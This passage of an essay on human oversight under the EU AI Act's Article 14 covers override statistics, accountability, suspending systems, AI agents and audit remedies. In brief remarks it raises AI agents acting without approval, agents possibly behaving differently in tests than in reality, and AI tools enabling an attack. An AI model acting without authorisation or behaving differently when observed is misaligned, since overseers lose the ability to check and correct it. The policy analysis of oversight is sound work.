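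This defence works best when the affected person can ask for a review, since people often know what the model has missed. Suppose an office refuses benefits to 1,000 people on a model's advice and 50 of the refusals are wrong. If wrongly refusing a benefit is as bad as wrongly granting one, an overseer who rereads all 1,000 files should reverse a refusal only on evidence more than 19 times as likely to turn up when the refusal is wrong as when it is right (950 ÷ 50). If 40 of the 50 people wrongly refused appeal, along with 100 of the others, an overseer who reads only the appeals needs evidence just over 2.5 times as likely (100 ÷ 40), and the appellants will probably supply some. But appeals don't reveal benefits granted by mistake, because nobody appeals against those, and a young child whom the hotline wrongly screens out cannot appeal at all.

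Overrides may also keep decisions answerable to voters and courts. A judge can require an official to give reasons, and voters can remove a mayor, but judges and voters have little power over a formula. This accountability matters even when the official is less accurate than the formula, because people may reasonably want a say in how the state treats them.

However, officials can be accountable without overriding a model in individual cases. Flint's elected leaders would have been just as responsible for the digging if they had told crews to follow the model's list. Green's worry about blame applies here, because if the law treats the caseworker who uses the system as the safeguard, the leaders who chose it may escape responsibility. Electoral pressure also did not clearly improve decisions in the bail court.

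A right to override could also be worth having even if people seldom use it well. The off-switch game formalizes this argument. If the few mistakes an overseer prevents are disastrous, the break-even precision is very low. But the argument holds only if the overseer notices disasters, and Sele and Chugunova's participants were less likely to correct large errors than small ones. It also assumes that people use the right sparingly, whereas recruiters overrode even a nearly perfect tool in about 15% of decisions.

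### Correcting decisions and stopping systems

Much of this disagreement comes from using "oversight" for two jobs. One is to correct individual decisions, as a judge does by releasing a defendant whom the algorithm would detain. The other is to stop a system that has gone wrong. Article 14 requires both to be possible and assigns both to the same overseers, but the two jobs call for different information and authority.

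An overseer needs facts about a case to correct the decision, but somebody needs to see the pattern across many cases to know whether to stop the system. Suppose a fault doubles a system's error rate from 5% to 10%. A caseworker who handles 20 cases a month will see about two errors instead of one, which could easily be chance. An office that handles 2,000 will have about 200 instead of 100, when chance alone would rarely move the number by more than 20. The office will notice the fault within a month if it finds out about the errors and somebody counts them.

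Allegheny's call screeners caught individual errors fairly well, investigating many of the families whose scores were too low. But they could hardly have identified the cause, and none of them knew that the software was losing data. A routine comparison of the displayed scores with the underlying records might have revealed the problem. Skilled workers' corrections may even hide a fault from managers by keeping the results looking normal.

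The person reviewing a system's outputs is also unlikely to have the authority to shut down the whole system, or to want that responsibility. Agency heads have that authority but face other pressures. Australia's government was slow to end robodebt, while Flint's quickly stopped using a good model. Evidence that caseworkers override too often is therefore a poor guide to whether their managers would stop a system too early or too late.

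The effect of stopping an AI system also depends on the system. A factory robot can halt in a safe state, as Article 14 requires, but when a county switches off a risk score, calls to the hotline keep coming in and staff go back to whatever method they used before. A manager who is considering switching off such a system should therefore compare it with its likely replacement, unless the harm is so bad that almost anything would be better.

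### From risk scores to AI agents

Nearly all the evidence about overrides comes from systems that make one narrow prediction. AI agents instead carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing a program or arranging a purchase, and may act without waiting for approval. Article 14 covers an agent if it serves one of the listed purposes or is part of a regulated product. The 2026 regulation also includes "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies in a list for the bodies that will assess high-risk systems.

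Some of the human weaknesses should carry over to the oversight of AI agents, because they have little to do with how the software works. People who overvalue their own information when they check facts will probably do the same when they check an agent's plan. Employees who fear blame may approve whatever their company recommends. The selective labels problem also carries over, because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done. Unlike a judge in a bail hearing, a developer can sometimes find out by copying the situation into a test environment and letting the agent proceed, but this is informative only if the agent behaves in the test as it would in reality.

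These figures do not apply to AI agents, whose work often has no countable outcome. The finding that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm depends on such an outcome, namely whether defendants missed court or were rearrested. If an agent writes a legal strategy or redesigns a company's software, the result may take years to judge, and experts may still disagree about it. Researchers then cannot easily calculate the agent's hit rate or the precision of the overrides, and no one can prove whether the agent or the overseer is the better judge.

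Overseeing an agent is also different because a caseworker who ignores a score still has to make the decision, whereas an agent may carry on unless somebody intervenes. Checking 200 steps at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes, perhaps longer than doing the task by hand. An organisation would have to choose which steps need approval, most obviously those where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending money. The agent may also know far more than the person about what it is doing. In the game about deleting files, this made it sometimes better for the assistant to act without asking, but the result assumed that the assistant shared the person's goals.

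Good average performance is weak evidence that an AI agent is safe to leave alone. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a serious failure. Its true rate of serious failure could still be about 0.3%, because an agent with that rate would pass all 1,000 tasks about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a company that gave it 100,000 tasks a day could expect about 300 serious failures daily. The number could be higher if the real tasks differ from the tests.

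An average can also leave out harm to other people. In late November 2026 attackers struck Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing. If so, the tools may have done exactly what their users wanted, in which case the users had no reason to override them and task completion rates would count the attack as a success. Protection has to come from someone else who can refuse or stop the work, such as the developer.

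The hardest case may be the development of AI. In the parliamentary transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham quotes a letter from the AI Security Institute reporting that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up the work. The Institute considers it highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build better AI with no human involvement. A company can quickly measure whether a new model scores higher on a test, but not whether it will be safe in situations that nobody has tried. Staff deciding whether to stop would have nothing like the repayment or arrest records that made it possible to study loan officers and judges.

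### Remedies aimed at overseers

Article 14 does not require overseers to record why they depart from a system's output. Recording reasons would take little effort, and it would let an organisation apply Meehl's test to each type of reason. But nobody seems to have tested whether writing down a reason improves the decision. In Kentucky, a two-word reason was enough to meet such a requirement. Requiring reasons may simply discourage overrides, including good ones. Green lists written justification and a supervisor's approval among the practices that still need evaluation.

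The evidence is slightly better for asking people to make their own decision before they see the system's. Green cites experiments in which this helped people to use an algorithm's advice. Asking for a decision first also produces a record of what the person would have done alone, what the system recommended and what the person finally decided. An organisation can use this record to see whether its staff and the system each improve on the other's decisions.

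Individual overseers are hard to audit because each may have few overrides whose outcomes can be observed. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the average judge handled about 610 cases in three and a half years and overrode the algorithm in about 110. Slightly fewer than half of those overrides released the defendant, so the court could observe the outcomes of only about 50 per judge. If half of the 50 went well, the margin of error on the judge's success rate would be about 14 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to identify a very bad judge but not to rank the rest. An audit of all the overrides made for the same reason, or by the same office, would have more cases. It could also check for racial disparities, as Green recommends.

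Even a large audit will be missing some outcomes. Where mistakes do little harm, an agency can fill the gap by checking a random sample of the cases its staff passed over. Boston, for example, could have sent inspectors to a few randomly chosen restaurants they had skipped. A court cannot release defendants at random to see what they do, but it can compare judges who see similar cases, as the researchers did.

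Feedback on outcomes has the strongest theoretical support of any remedy, but it is the least tested in field trials. Overseers would need feedback on more than the cases in which they acted, or it could mislead them in the way de Véricourt and Gurkan describe. The feedback should also address the particular mistake they are making, which differed between the radiologists and the fact-checkers. It still might not work, because seeing a good model's errors made people less willing to use it in the 2015 experiments.

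These remedies don't address the decision to abandon a whole system, which did the most damage in Flint. Green's procedure covers adoption, but the same reasoning applies to abandonment. An agency that drops a system could be required to publish its reasons, compare the system with its replacement and let an outside body check the results. Something like this happened only in Flint, among the cases here, where a court helped restore the model. The plaintiffs there had a settlement they could enforce and records of what each dig had found. Oregon residents had no similar way to find out whether the state's new screening method was better than its old score.

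Requiring a review before an agency can abandon any system would be dangerous, however, because it would give a government another reason to keep a harmful system running. An agency should be able to suspend a system immediately and justify the decision afterwards, say within three months. Delaying a system's adoption mostly postpones its advantages, but when a system is wrongly cutting people's benefits or charging them for debts they do not owe, each week of delay in suspending it harms more people.

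The European Commission may at least close one loophole that worried Green. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human does not remove a system from the high-risk category, because it does not change the system's purpose. A company therefore could not avoid the Act's other requirements by assigning an employee to oversee the system.
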